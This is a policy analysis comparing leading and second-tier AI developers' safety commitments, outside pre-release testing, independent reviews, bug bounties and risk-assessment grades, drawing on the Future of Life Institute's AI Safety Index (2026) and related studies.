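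The White House commitments covered weaker developers better than the Seoul commitments did a year later. In July 2023, they applied only to models more powerful than the best then available. When eight more companies signed in September, including Cohere and Nvidia, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Cohere's next major model could therefore be covered even if it trailed OpenAI's. The Seoul commitments returned to using the most advanced models as the benchmark.

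### Who tested the flagship models

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, has much newer evidence. The institute's staff collected documents and survey answers on nine companies up to 3 June, and a panel of seven experts graded the companies. The index covers the three leading developers but only two of the second-tier companies in the table above, xAI and Meta. The other four are Mistral and the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek.

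The most useful part is the evidence on outside testing before release, which the institute gathered for one flagship model per company.

| Developer and model | Outside testers named | Access | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | AISI | Pre-release versions, with full reasoning text for the alignment tests | Not stated |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, CAISI, AISI | Up to three weeks, including a version that rarely refuses requests | Finished after broad internal use began |
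| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Up to three weeks, with safety filters off | Not stated |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Scale AI, Handshake AI, Deloitte, Faculty AI, Frontier Design | A version that rarely refuses requests | Finished before broad internal use began |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | None | Not stated | Not stated |

Meta named the most outsiders, even though it promises in its framework to use outside experts only "where appropriate". It was also the only company to say that outsiders had finished their work before its own staff began using the model widely. That order is safer because a model can do damage inside the company before its release. Anthropic scored highest for its written promises but named the fewest outsiders of the four companies that named any.

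A long list of outside testers doesn't guarantee deep or independent testing. Some of Meta's eight groups helped to plan biology tests and interpret the results, and the institute found no statement about their financial or commercial ties to Meta. AISI is a government body and doesn't need Anthropic's business. OpenAI disclosed more about independence. Of the outside organisations it discussed, it listed only CAISI, AISI and METR as having no financial ties to OpenAI or material commercial dependency on it. METR's work was not specifically on GPT-5.5.

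In the survey, companies also disclosed facts they had left out of their own reports. Google had described the outside testers of Gemini 3 Pro without naming them, but in the survey it named three for the next version. It said it pays its testers regardless of what they conclude and writes the public summary of their findings itself. OpenAI said that some testers, including the two government institutes, sometimes prefer to keep their full findings private, so the developer isn't always responsible when findings go unpublished.

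The longest access that OpenAI or Google gave any tester was between two and three weeks. Both companies will need to allow more time to meet the EU code's usual minimum of 20 business days.

xAI's entry was already out of date. The institute used the card for Grok 4.1, from November 2025, although xAI had let outside evaluators test an early version of Grok 4.20 by April 2026. xAI could have corrected the record in the survey, but for the first time since the index began, it didn't return one. The other four companies in the table did.

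### Reviews and rewards for finding faults

The institute also looked for independent reviews of each company's own safety tests, in which an outsider checks whether the company ran the tests properly and drew the right conclusions. It recorded "Not Mentioned" for all nine companies.

This assessment is too negative about Anthropic. METR had published several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports by June. The institute's evidence covered only one model, Claude Opus 4.7, while METR reviewed reports on other models or on several at once. One panel member wrote that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". The claim about audits is fair if it refers to compliance, because Anthropic has never published a third-party check of its compliance.

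For comparison, the institute gave its panel the audit rules in Illinois's SB 315, which it lists among state laws in force or due to take effect. From 2028, large developers will have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they have met the law's requirements on safety frameworks. The auditor must get unredacted copies of everything the company publishes under the law, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. None of the voluntary promises from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google is nearly as strict. The duty would also apply to second-tier developers if they are large enough.

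Bug bounties reward outsiders for finding faults, so a developer can hear from people it might not have hired. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new way to get past its biology safeguards, and OpenAI offered $25,000 in a similar programme for GPT-5.5. Both made participants sign confidentiality agreements. Google pays up to $20,000 and lets researchers decide when to publish if they give it notice.

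Meta offers bounties of up to $30,000, but only for privacy and security faults, according to the index's detailed evidence. This is hard to reconcile with the index's summary, which praises the bounties for covering catastrophic risks. xAI's programme explicitly excludes model behaviour, so it would pay nothing to someone who got Grok to explain how to make a nerve agent.

The panel gave all three leading developers a C+ for risk assessment, the part of the index that includes outside testing, reviews and bounties. Meta got a D+ and xAI a D−. On the usual American scale, where an A is worth 4, the leading developers average 2.3 and the two second-tier companies 1.0. Half of the indicators in this part concern internal tests, and the experts could weight the indicators as they liked, so Meta's low grade doesn't mean the panel thought its outside testing was poor. The panel criticised Meta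 for leaving out tests of manipulation, for instance.

The Future of Life Institute's previous *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave both Meta and xAI a D for risk assessment. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Meta has since risen from sixth to fourth in the overall ranking, while xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh. The two companies' frameworks diverged over the same period.

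### Where promises and conduct differ

Whether Google or Meta ranks higher depends on what the researchers measured. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% overall and Google 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta makes more explicit commitments in its framework, while Google publishes more safety research and model cards, which their method doesn't credit. Google also arranges more outside testing than readers would expect from its framework alone.

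Anthropic and OpenAI are at or near the top in all four studies. Nvidia and Cohere are behind in the three that include them, and xAI does poorly in the three that include it. Microsoft's and Amazon's written promises score reasonably well, but the only study of the four that rates their conduct covers nothing after 2024, and neither company had published a safety framework by then.
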